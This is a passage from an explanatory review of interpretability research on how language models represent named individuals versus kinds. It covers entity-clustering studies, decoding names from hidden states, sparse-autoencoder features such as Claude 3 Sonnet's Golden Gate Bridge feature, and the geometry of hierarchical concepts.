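These three steps don't require the model to have a single representation of the Space Needle that it uses for both the tower's name and descriptions of it, and there is some evidence against one. Meng and colleagues developed a method for rewriting single facts in a model's weights and found that the edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The first sentence starts from a name and the second from a description, and if both led to one shared record of the tower, one edit should be enough. But such inferences call for caution because, as Geva and colleagues note, Hase and colleagues could change facts by editing weights outside the places where the facts seemed to be stored. The effects of an edit may therefore be a poor guide to how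 the model organises its knowledge.

A more direct approach is to compare a model's states across many mentions of the same thing. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, using about 160,000 sentences that mention some 7,900 named entities. They tested whether the states differ between things that share a name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the American state, and whether they stay stable when one thing has several names, such as the rugby team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

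The words that show which Georgia a sentence is about may come after the name. Sakata and colleagues therefore gave each model every sentence twice in a row and took the state at the last token of the name in the second copy. The scores below describe a model that has already processed the whole sentence, an advantage it lacks when it processes a sentence only once.

### Purity and inverse purity

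The scoring method computes the centroid of each entity's mentions, then assigns every mention to the cluster with the nearest centroid. If the representations are good, each cluster will contain all the mentions of one entity and no others.

Take an invented set of ten mentions of "Georgia", of which five refer to the country, three to the state and two to the painter Georgia O'Keeffe. Suppose they fall into clusters like this:

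| Nearest centroid | Mentions of the country | Mentions of the state | Mentions of the painter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| State | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Painter | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Purity measures how far each cluster consists of a single entity, whichever entity that is. The largest groups in the three clusters have 5, 1 and 2 mentions, so purity is 8/10, or 0.8. Inverse purity measures how many mentions ended up in their own entity's cluster. Here these are 5, 1 and 1, which gives 7/10, or 0.7. The two differ because the painter's cluster is mostly about the state, which purity does not penalize. They combine into an F1 score in the same way as precision and recall:

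$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 + 0.7} \approx 0.75.$$

Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against difficulty and reported the area under the curve, which is roughly an average over easy and hard cases. For ambiguous names, difficulty is the entropy of what a name refers to,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of mentions that refer to entity *i*. "Ohio" meant the state 198 times and the river 12 times in their data, which gives 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" was spread over a city, its university, a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency, which gives 1.20. For aliases, difficulty is the average share of letters one has to change to turn one name into another.

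### Namesakes separate early, and aliases drift apart again

The five models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous names and between 0.66 and a little over 0.8 on varied names, each at its best layer. The comparison with simpler vectors and between layers is more informative:

| Vectors | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| A random vector for every mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| One random vector for every name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
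| FastText, a set of static word vectors | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2, best layer | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 0 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

At layer 0 of Llama-2 7B, every mention of "Georgia" has the same vector, because the model has only looked up its token vectors. In a two-dimensional plot, mentions of the country and the state are mixed together. By layer 8, they form clearly separate groups, and the score for ambiguous names has risen from 0.38 to 0.87.

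A large part of this rise may come simply from the vectors no longer being identical. Most of it happens in the first layer, and using a random vector for every mention already scores 0.67. Random vectors probably do well here because each one helps form its own entity's centroid and only a few entities share each name. The difference between 0.67 and 0.87 is better evidence that the states carry information about which Georgia a sentence means.

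Even that information might be about topics rather than individuals. Sentences about the country tend to mention Tbilisi, while sentences about the U.S. state tend to mention Atlanta, and the model's hidden state at "Georgia" can reflect those surrounding words. The hidden states for an ambiguous common noun like "bank" could separate into rivers and finance in the same way. A stricter test would use sentences that are identical except for a small clue to which Georgia they mean.

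Aliases are a harder test because the model has to group names that may share no letters. Random vectors fail completely, but FastText scores 0.61, presumably because many aliases share a word. GPT-2 does only slightly better. Llama-2 7B reaches 0.82 in its early layers and then falls to 0.64, while its score for ambiguous names stays high. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word in the later layers disturbs the grouping. This seems plausible, because two names for one team may well be followed by different words.

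All the models did worse when the names were very dissimilar. In cases like the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also went by "Taugrés", Llama-2 7B's F1 was only 0.5. The problem also affects what the model writes. Sakata and colleagues asked it when various organisations were founded and where they have their headquarters, using different names for each organisation. An average of 71 percent of the names led to the most common answer for 20 organisations with similar names, compared with 39 percent for 20 with dissimilar names. At least for Llama-2 7B, some of what the model can recall about an organisation depends on which name is used.

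### What 20 supervised dimensions can show

All these scores use states reduced to 20 dimensions, from 4,096 in the case of Llama-2 7B. The reduction was necessary because distances become unreliable when there are too many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, random vectors get an F1 of 0.99 on the full data, higher than any of the models. With 20, random vectors get 0.01 and Llama-2 7B gets 0.91.

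But the method that chose the 20 dimensions, linear discriminant analysis, is supervised, which means that it uses the correct labels. It looks for directions *w* that make the following ratio large:

$$J(w) = \frac{w^{\top} S_B\, w}{w^{\top} S_W\, w}.$$

Here *S*_B measures how far the centroids of different entities are from one another, and *S*_W measures how widely the mentions of each entity scatter around their own centroid. Sakata and colleagues specified which mentions refer to the same entity, and the method found the directions along which those mentions group together.

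We can conclude from this that the states contain information about which entity a mention refers to, and that a simple linear method can extract most of it, but not that the model itself groups mentions by entity. If someone labelled the same mentions as cities, teams and politicians, the method might find directions that separate those kinds just as easily. The random vectors are also not a full control, because Sakata and colleagues generated them directly in 20 dimensions, without using the labels to choose directions that separate them. A more convincing test would be to choose the directions using some entities and then try them on others. If they still separated the new entities, the model would have something like a general-purpose way of marking which individual a text is about.

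There is some evidence that the model can use the information. Sakata and colleagues inserted the state for a mention of an entity, such as San Diego, into a question about whether "X" refers to San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It may have done so partly by matching the name, since the state comes from a token of that name. An entity's accuracy on this task was also only weakly correlated, at about 0.18, with how well its mentions were separated.

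### The name inside the state

Morand and colleagues tested how much of the name the state preserves. They took the state at the last token of a name, inserted it into the same model in place of an ordinary token vector, and added a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. From these two vectors alone, the best models reproduced up to 65 percent of the names exactly. When it could also copy from the original sentence, Microsoft's Phi-2 reached 93 percent.

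Asked to reproduce "Rangoon", Phi-2 wrote "Yangon", another name for the same city. This counts as an error, but it is what one would expect if the state represented the city and not only the word. In other errors, "Guenther Huber" became "Peter Huber", and Wenchang became Changsha, another Chinese city. In these cases the state apparently preserved the kind of thing but not the individual. Rarer names were harder to reproduce, and rarity mattered more than the number of tokens.

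Information about a name is also partly separate from information about the thing it names. Averaging the states of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to reproduce than using the last token alone, but made facts about the thing harder to predict. Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 examples to turn a landmark's state into the state of its country, as from the Eiffel Tower to France. The map worked for 74 percent of new landmarks. It worked best with the last token ("le" in the Space Needle example), where Geva and colleagues had found the attributes.

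The same technique can show what a model associates with a description. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", Phi-2's state at "Lights" produced "Paris", and its state at "landmark" produced "Eiffel Tower". However, "Eiffel Tower" appeared only at the last layer, where the state mainly determines the next word. Since the tower's name is a natural continuation of the phrase, this result doesn't establish that the description led the model to a representation of the tower.

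### Attributes as parts of a representation

If a simple linear map can get from a landmark to its country, the country may be a component of the landmark's state. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, developed this idea into a mathematical model. They give every possible attribute a code, which is a list of numbers that are each 1 or −1. The vector for an individual is then just the codes of its attributes, one after another. For the Space Needle it might be

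$$x = (v_{\text{Seattle}},\; v_{\text{United States}},\; v_{1962}),$$

with one block each for its city, its country and the year it opened. A question about the city has to pick out the first block. An MLP can do this by computing, for every number *z* in a block,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z - p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z - p),$$

where the penalty *p* is 0 for the block in question and at least 2 for the others. With *p* = 0, a 1 stays 1 and a −1 stays −1. With *p* = 2, both terms are zero, so the other blocks disappear.

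Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the length of the vectors needed to represent individuals grows only with the logarithm of the number of individuals. They then trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with random attributes. With 128 dimensions, the networks learned all the facts for up to 16 relations. When the subjects' vectors were random and stayed fixed during training, the networks needed 512 dimensions.

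To check whether the MLP stored facts or only selected them, they froze it, made up new facts, and calculated new subject vectors to match. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts correctly, so it had evidently learned to select. This differs from Geva and colleagues' account, in which MLP layers supply the attributes and attention does most of the selecting. Both accounts can hold if a large model first builds up a bundle of attributes over its early layers. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest something similar for multi-token names.

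This picture comes close to treating an individual as a very detailed description, which is also how some philosophers have explained names. The real test would be two subjects with the same description. An exact replica of the Space Needle, with the same attributes in every block, would get the same vector as the original. But the theory excludes such cases because it assumes that every subject has a different attribute within each relation, so no two towers can be in the same city.

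### People, buildings and programming languages

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for such components in five pretrained models, using 4,610 named things in five categories. For each relation, such as a building's architect, they trained a linear probe to map the subject's state to the direction the model uses to output the answer's first token. They then tested the probe on subjects it had not been trained on. If a probe trained on other buildings works for the Space Needle, it must rely on a component that the Space Needle shares with them.

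The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first in the whole vocabulary and 0.5 if it always comes second. Averaged over the five models, the results were as follows:

| Category | Layer 0 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 |

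A programming language is less clearly an individual than a person or a building. Python has a name, a designer and a year of origin, but also many versions and implementations. Yet the attributes of programming languages are about as easy to decode as those of buildings. Films have the lowest scores, so attributes are not consistently easier to decode for things that are more clearly individuals.

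The score rises from layer 0 to the best layer by 0.25 for people, 0.19 for buildings and 0.10 for programming languages. The best layer for buildings is the last one in all five models, but for programming languages it is between a quarter and half of the way through the network in four of the five.

There are simpler explanations for this result than that clear individuals need more assembly. Names like "Python" are short and may need no assembly at all. The questions also differ, since a programming language's typing discipline has only a few possible values, while a building's height has very many. A fair comparison would need to match names for length and ask about attributes that are equally hard to guess.

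The evidence from pretrained models is also only correlational, since Ravfogel and colleagues tested only their small, specially trained transformers to see whether a network uses the attributes. However, the main finding does not depend on their data, which they compiled with Claude's help. On a separate dataset drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata, limited to facts that each model could recall, the probes' first choice was right 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always giving the most common answer.

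### The missing comparison with kinds

None of these studies of entity representations ran the same analysis on a matched set of kinds. Sakata and colleagues used only named entities, so they did not measure whether mentions of "suspension bridge" and its paraphrases cluster together. They suggest that overlap between individuals could help represent a wider category such as artists, but they did not test this. The earlier study of characters in novels did apply the same test to names and common nouns.

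Morand and colleagues come closest to a control. When they replaced the names with random three-token sequences, Phi-2 could reproduce only 9 percent of them without context, compared with 65 percent of names. They take this as strong evidence that models represent entities in a specific way. But a random sequence is neither an individual nor a kind, and they acknowledge that the ability might extend to other meaningful units. For example, a model might reproduce the name of a kind, such as "suspension bridge", as well as it reproduces "Space Needle".

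One of Geva and colleagues' examples hints that the same mechanism works for kinds. They display the states of several subjects, including Joe Montana, the composer Ferruccio Busoni and the Chromecast, a device for streaming video to a television. Like Tylenol, the Chromecast is a kind despite its capital letter, since a person can own two of them. GPT-J's state for it yields "device", "HDMI", "USB" and "Google", much as the state for Montana yields facts about Montana. A single example proves little, but it fits the mechanism, since no step depends on the subject being an individual. If the same layers add "cables" and "towers" at the end of "suspension bridge", then these studies describe how a transformer recalls information about any familiar subject.

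## 2024: the Golden Gate Bridge feature beside features for landmarks

Templeton and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison with kinds, because they examined the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet next to the features for tourist attractions and transport structures. Anthropic released the model in March 2024. The results date from May 2024, although a preprint appeared only in May 2026.

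"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where the researchers expected to find abstract features. The SAEs have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and a label such as 34M/31164353 gives the SAE and the feature's number in it.

### What activates the three features

Feature 34M/31164353 is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge. The texts that activate it most include a remark about the park next to the bridge and someone's plan to see the bridge before sunset. Another describes a different bridge, apparently the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, which people often compare to the Golden Gate Bridge because of its similar colour.

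The feature is also active for pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Templeton and colleagues tested it on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every language, it had the highest average activation of any feature.

Feature 1M/887839 responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues cite examples mentioning the pyramids, the Alamo and the Louvre. Feature 1M/3 responds to transit infrastructure such as trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and even to wormholes. Its examples include an unnamed bridge that every train line has to cross and the Transbay Tube, a rail tunnel under San Francisco Bay. Both features also respond to relevant pictures.

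Most of the examples for the tourist attraction feature mention individual attractions rather than tourist attractions in general. The feature may therefore mark something that many individuals share, which is one way a model could represent that they belong to a kind. The transit feature responds both to named structures and to bridges and tunnels in general.

### Scores from 0 to 3

Templeton and colleagues had a larger Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each feature's description fits the text that activates it. They used about 1,000 activations per feature and the following scale:

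| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole context |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to text further away |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the activating text, or related to text close by |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the activating text |

For all three features, the rater judged the texts that activated the feature strongly to be highly consistent with its description, and the scores fell as activation weakened. The bridge feature also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The transit feature also activates weakly on assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through.

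The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the two general features therefore score alike on this measure, but this is weak evidence that they share the same structure. The scale measures how well a description fits, not how many things it covers, so a feature for one bridge and a feature for all infrastructure can both score 3. Templeton and colleagues also chose these features for being easy to interpret and don't present them as typical.

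### Two dictionaries of different sizes

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the bridge feature comes from the 34-million dictionary, while the two general features come from the 1-million dictionary. A larger dictionary has room for rarer subjects, so its features tend to be narrower whether they stand for individuals or kinds. Any difference between the bridge feature and the general ones could therefore be due to dictionary size.

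A fairer comparison was possible, because both dictionaries contain features of both sorts. The 1-million dictionary has a feature for the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and the 34-million dictionary has one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. Templeton and colleagues do not report scores or steering results for that landmark feature, but they do list the five features of the 34-million dictionary that are most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". In order of strength, these respond to:

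1. the Golden Gate Bridge
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, again across languages
5. names of landmarks.

All five come from the same dictionary and are active at the same token, so dictionary size can't explain the differences between them. The feature for the individual is active alongside features for its name and for kinds it belongs to. The fourth feature separates "Bridge" in a proper name, such as "Königin-Luise-Brücke", from "bridge" as a common noun. This might mean that the model marks individuals as individuals, but as with word vectors, it might only reflect how people use names.

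In an experiment with the 1-million dictionary, features for individuals and a kind contributed to the same calculation. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", switched off each active feature in turn, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer, Sacramento, over Albany. The five features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

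When the model instead had to name the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The features for individuals and the feature for capitals seem to contribute in the same way, each when it is relevant to the question. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the same method revealed no interesting intermediate steps for some other sentences.

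### Steering and Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues steered the model by holding a feature at a multiple of its highest observed activation at every token. With the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the research, the steered model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", whereas it normally says it has none. With the transit feature at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The written account does not describe an effect for the tourist attraction feature.

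The two features come from different dictionaries, and the researchers steered them at different strengths, so the contrast in results may not reflect the difference between one particular bridge and bridges in general. The strengths are also unnatural, since Templeton and colleagues typically had to exceed a feature's observed range to get interesting results. Values of around a hundred times the observed maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

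Anthropic also made a steered model available to the public for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), when users asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the blogger Willison describes asking for names for a pet pelican. The model suggested "Golden Gate" because of the pelican's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables".

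These answers contain facts about the bridge as well as its name, but the facts need not come from the feature's direction. Steering may only have made the model likely to write the name. Once the name is in the text, the model can recall the colour and the toll from it, as it would from any other input.

A better test would be to see what the model writes when it avoids the name. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, the user riceissa (2024) asked it to play a game in which it could not mention the bridge or San Francisco. When asked where it was, the model hinted at a bright orange colour and churning fog, but it lost the round by mentioning San Francisco, which it denied being near. In another attempt, it described wind, mist and cargo ships before naming the bridge. This suggests that steering affects more than the use of the name. But this is a single conversation, and the name had already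 come up many times.

### The nearest features

Templeton and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare the bridge feature's direction with those of other features. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are close by. Anthropic's summary also lists Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in the city. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are further away, and features for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still.

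These neighbours include an island, a sports team, a politician, an earthquake and a film, but no bridge. The closest ones have little in common except a link to San Francisco or California. The directions around this feature seem to be organised by association rather than by kind. Association also caused errors in the classifiers that used word vectors.

Features for other bridges may be far from the Golden Gate Bridge feature because other features already represent the fact that it is a bridge, so the specific feature doesn't have to. But by the same reasoning, the feature for Alcatraz should also be far away, because the model has separate features for San Francisco. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model a picture of the bridge and left out features that were also active for a picture of Taylor Swift, two of the top four features were for places and things in San Francisco.

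The named neighbours are also only examples from a larger map, so there may be other bridges nearby that the researchers didn't mention. General features have similar neighbourhoods. Features for particular diseases, vaccines and organ systems are near a feature for immunology, and these are related to immunology but are not types of it. The pattern around the Golden Gate Bridge is therefore not evidence that models arrange individuals differently from more general subjects.

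### Are most activations about something else?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post written shortly after the public demonstration ended, objects to the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", comparing it to calling water "the drowning liquid". The author agrees that the name fits very strong activations, but estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that these make up less than 10 percent of the total. By Anthropic's own scale, the text that produces a median activation is irrelevant to the bridge.

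The post also argues that Anthropic's presentation hides the problem. The feature browser groups examples into equal intervals of activation strength, so the rare strong activations get as much space as the common weak ones. Steering at ten times the feature's maximum activation also doesn't show what the feature does at a tenth of that maximum.

One reply is that a simple count of activations is misleading, because removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The commenter suggests weighting each activation by its strength. With *f*(*t*) for the feature's activation at token *t*, and *G* for the tokens that are about the bridge, the weighted share is

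$$\frac{\sum_{t \in G} f(t)}{\sum_{t} f(t)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 activations are about the bridge and have a strength of 0.8 each, while the other 900 have a strength of 0.05 each. The bridge accounts for 10 percent of the activations, but 64 percent when they are weighted by strength, since 80/(80 + 45) = 0.64.

Templeton and colleagues similarly report in their paper that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. A similar suggestion in the post is to treat a feature as active only above about half its maximum. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research reports, describes a test of features that weights examples by activation strength.

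These replies are reasonable about what the feature mostly adds to the residual stream but less convincing about what it detects, since a detector for one bridge should not activate on anything else. The commenter who proposed the weighting also accepts that weak activations matter somewhat, because the model may use them in other calculations.

What the weak activations show also depends on their cause. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including that weaker activations represent lower confidence or related ideas, that the SAE separates features imperfectly, and that overlapping directions interfere with one another. If interference is the cause, the model may represent the bridge quite precisely, and text about Alcatraz may activate the feature slightly only because the directions for Alcatraz and the bridge are similar. The weak activations and the neighbouring features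 would then reflect the same overlap, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### The bridge, its name or a topic

The feature could represent the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge", the bridge itself, or a topic with the bridge at its centre that also takes in the city, the bay and sightseeing. These readings make different predictions, and only some of them have a reported result:

| Input | If it is the phrase | If it is the bridge | If it is a topic | Reported result |
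|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Wikipedia sentence in another language | Silent | Strong | Strong | Highest average activation |
| A picture of the bridge | Silent | Strong | Strong | Top feature after filtering |
| Another landmark in San Francisco | Silent | Silent | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| A similar bridge elsewhere | Silent | Silent | Silent or weak | Weak |
| A description that never uses the name | Silent | Strong | Strong | No measurement |
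| A replica of the bridge in another place | Silent unless named | Silent | Silent or weak | No measurement |
| The phrase as the name of something else | Strong | Silent | Weak | No measurement |

The reading that the feature represents a phrase is the easiest to reject, because the feature responds to the name in other scripts and to pictures, which may contain no words. The same dictionary already has a separate feature for phrases with "Golden Gate", so there seems to be no need to save this reading by supposing that the feature represents the name in any language and that the model first converts pictures into the name.

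It is harder to tell whether the feature represents the bridge itself or a broader topic. The neighbouring features and the weak activations for other San Francisco landmarks fit a topic, but they also fit a precise representation of the bridge with some interference. The strongest activations favour the bridge, since almost all of them are on references to it rather than to the city in general. The steered model's output, which identifies the model as the bridge, is further evidence for this reading. A direction for San Francisco tourism should also produce answers about Alcatraz and cable cars. The feature is clearly centred on the bridge, but it is unknown how sharply it separates the bridge from related things.

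### The missing controls

The most obvious gap in the evidence is the lack of text that describes the bridge without naming it. The Wikipedia sentences do both. The Chinese one, for example, names the bridge and then calls it a suspension bridge in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* mentions that the feature was active when users asked about famous bridges. This counts against the view that the feature represents a phrase. But a question about famous bridges isn't about any one bridge, so the result fits a feature for a topic at least as well as a feature for the bridge itself.

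Some features for other individuals seem to respond to more than a name. Templeton and colleagues found that many features for countries are active when a text describes the country as well as when it names it. One of the top examples for the Amelia Earhart feature is about the pilot's disappearance in 1937 during an attempt to fly around the world. The displayed excerpt refers to her only as "her", though her name may well have appeared earlier in the text.

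Templeton and colleagues report that similar bridges activate the feature weakly, but they don't say how weakly or whether colour makes a difference. The Lisbon example doesn't help because it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge by name. One would need descriptions and pictures of Lisbon's red 25 de Abril Bridge that don't mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and would need to compare them with those of a grey suspension bridge and a San Francisco landmark that isn't a bridge.

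Replicas of the Golden Gate Bridge would be the most informative control for whether the feature represents an individual or a kind, because only a replica can match a very detailed description of the bridge without being the bridge. The test needs text that fully describes the replica and makes clear that it stands somewhere else, since a close-up picture would not show which bridge it is.

A simpler check, proposed in the forum post, is to collect occurrences of the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and measure how often the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had difficulty measuring how reliably a feature responds to text that fits its description, so the feature may miss many mentions of the bridge.

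No published study seems to run all these controls on one feature, even in open models. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the public demonstration using the Eiffel Tower and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found the task harder than one might expect. The aim was to develop a systematic method for steering with SAEs, not to test whether a feature responds to one particular tower. But the Eiffel Tower would be a good subject for the missing controls because it has well-known replicas, including one about half its height in Las Vegas.

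## 2024 to 2026: whether an individual is represented as the narrowest kind

A model might represent the Golden Gate Bridge the same way it represents kinds of bridges. It could represent bridges in general, add some detail for suspension bridges, and add a little more for the Golden Gate Bridge. An individual would then be the narrowest kind in a hierarchy, and the step from "suspension bridge" to the Golden Gate Bridge should look like the step from "bridge" to "suspension bridge".

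Researchers have studied hierarchies in language models in two ways. Some measure how the vectors for wider and narrower categories lie relative to one another. Others train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes and observe how specific features replace general ones.

### Categories as vectors

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has one vector, which the model multiplies by its final state to get that token's score.

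Their starting point is a requirement about steering. Adding a vector for "animal" to the final state should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't favour mammals over birds. Otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". They prove that a perfect vector ℓ for a category *w* must have the same product with every word in the category and a product of zero with every other word:

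$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b_w & \text{if } y \text{ belongs to } w,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here *g*(*y*) is the vector for the word *y* after a rescaling explained below, and *b* is a positive number. "Cat" is then exactly as much an animal word as "dog". Park and colleagues choose the length of ℓ so that its square is also *b*. With the lengths fixed like this, the step from a category to a narrower one is at right angles to the wider category's vector:

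$$\ell_{\text{wide}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{narrow}} - \ell_{\text{wide}}) = 0.$$

As an invented example, let "bridge" be (3, 0, 0), "suspension bridge" (3, 2, 0) and "arch bridge" (3, 0, 2). The step from "bridge" to "suspension bridge" is (0, 2, 0), and the step from "suspension bridge" to "arch bridge" is (0, −2, 2). Both steps are at right angles to "bridge", because their dot products with (3, 0, 0) are zero. Adding more of the "bridge" vector therefore favours neither type over the other. The two types still have a cosine similarity of 9/13, or about 0.69, because they share the "bridge" component.

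A set of alternatives, such as the types of bridge, becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides and one corner for each alternative. Two types give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron.

If an individual is the narrowest kind, going from "suspension bridge" to the Golden Gate Bridge should add one more step of the same sort. With a fourth dimension, "suspension bridge" becomes (3, 2, 0, 0) and the Golden Gate Bridge might be (3, 2, 0, 1). The step between them is (0, 0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to the vector for "suspension bridge".

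### What Park and colleagues tested

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet and kept those with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. No individual has 50 one-token names, so none of these categories can be an individual. An individual's name could at most be one of the words in a category.

The method would also be hard to extend to individuals. It estimates a category's vector partly from how much the vectors of its words vary, and a single name has no variation to measure. "Golden Gate Bridge" also lacks the kind of vector the method uses, because it is not a single token.

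Park and colleagues define narrower categories by inclusion, counting one category as narrower than another when its words are a subset of the other's. An individual could enter this scheme only as the set of its names, which makes it a one-member kind. The theory therefore can't be used to tell whether a model represents membership separately from inclusion.

For kinds, the predictions hold fairly well. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

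They also calculated the effect of adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" to the model's final state. The log-odds of an animal word over a plant word rise by 5.13 on average, while those of a reptile word over a mammal word change by only −0.06. But the second figure has a standard deviation of 1.22, so the change still favours some reptile words over some mammal words. The result follows from the word vectors alone and is the same for every text, so it adds little evidence about how the model processes a sentence.

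### Made-up categories can pass the same test

The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that these right angles occur almost everywhere. It repeats the analysis with categories of emotions, with five nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and with random vectors in place of trained ones, and finds that the plots look much the same.

One reason is that random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors is typically within about 0.02 of zero. Another reason is the rescaling, known as whitening, which spreads the vocabulary's vectors evenly in all directions and so brings them closer to right angles.

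A simple case shows how little the result then depends on meaning. Suppose that three words have vectors *a*, *b* and *c* of length 1, all at right angles. The vector that satisfies Park and colleagues' definition for the category containing these words is their average:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{3}(a + b + c), \qquad \ell \cdot a = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \ell \cdot \ell = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \ell \cdot (a - \ell) = 0.$$

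In such a space, the step from any category to any of its members is at right angles to the category, even when the words name things as unrelated as a bridge, a sandwich and a day of the week. So finding this right angle for "suspension bridge" and the Golden Gate Bridge would not by itself show that the model treats the individual as a narrower kind.

In a reply, Park agreed that the first version of the paper didn't have enough baselines and described new ones. When a random category replaces the true parent, the cosine is far from zero, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. Shuffled vectors still produce right angles if the narrower category's words remain a subset of the wider one's, which confirms part of the objection. The decisive control breaks this subset relation by estimating each category from its own random 70 percent of words. The real vectors then remain nearly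 perpendicular, while the shuffled ones don't.

The simple case also explains this last result. Suppose that a wide category has *n* words, all at right angles, and that a narrow category has half of them. With separate 70 percent samples, the average values are

$$\ell_{\text{wide}} \cdot \ell_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \ell_{\text{wide}} \cdot \ell_{\text{wide}} = \frac{1}{0.7\,n}.$$

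The two no longer cancel, and the cosine is about −0.24, or about −0.16 if the narrow category has a quarter of the words. Park and colleagues mention a value of −0.2 for this control. This problem doesn't arise with real animal words because they resemble one another, so two different samples have nearly the same average.

The words of a natural category do share a component, despite the objection. This is a finding about kinds, and the same control cannot be run on an individual with one name, because it requires taking 70 percent of a set of words.

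### From Lionel Messi to soccer player

Individuals do appear in the hierarchies that Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They examined the middle layers of four models, which let them include names of several tokens. Their data cover five domains, and the lowest step is not the same relation in all of them. The scores are for Llama 3.1 8B:

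| Domain | Example of the lowest step | Relation | Accuracy | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | Lionel Messi – soccer player | Membership | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | Toyota – automotive company | Membership | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | Panther – Carnivora | Inclusion | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Research topics | Information retrieval – information systems | Narrower and wider topic | 0.52 | 0.35 |
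| Locations | Cairo – Egypt | Part and whole | 0.68 | 0.67 |

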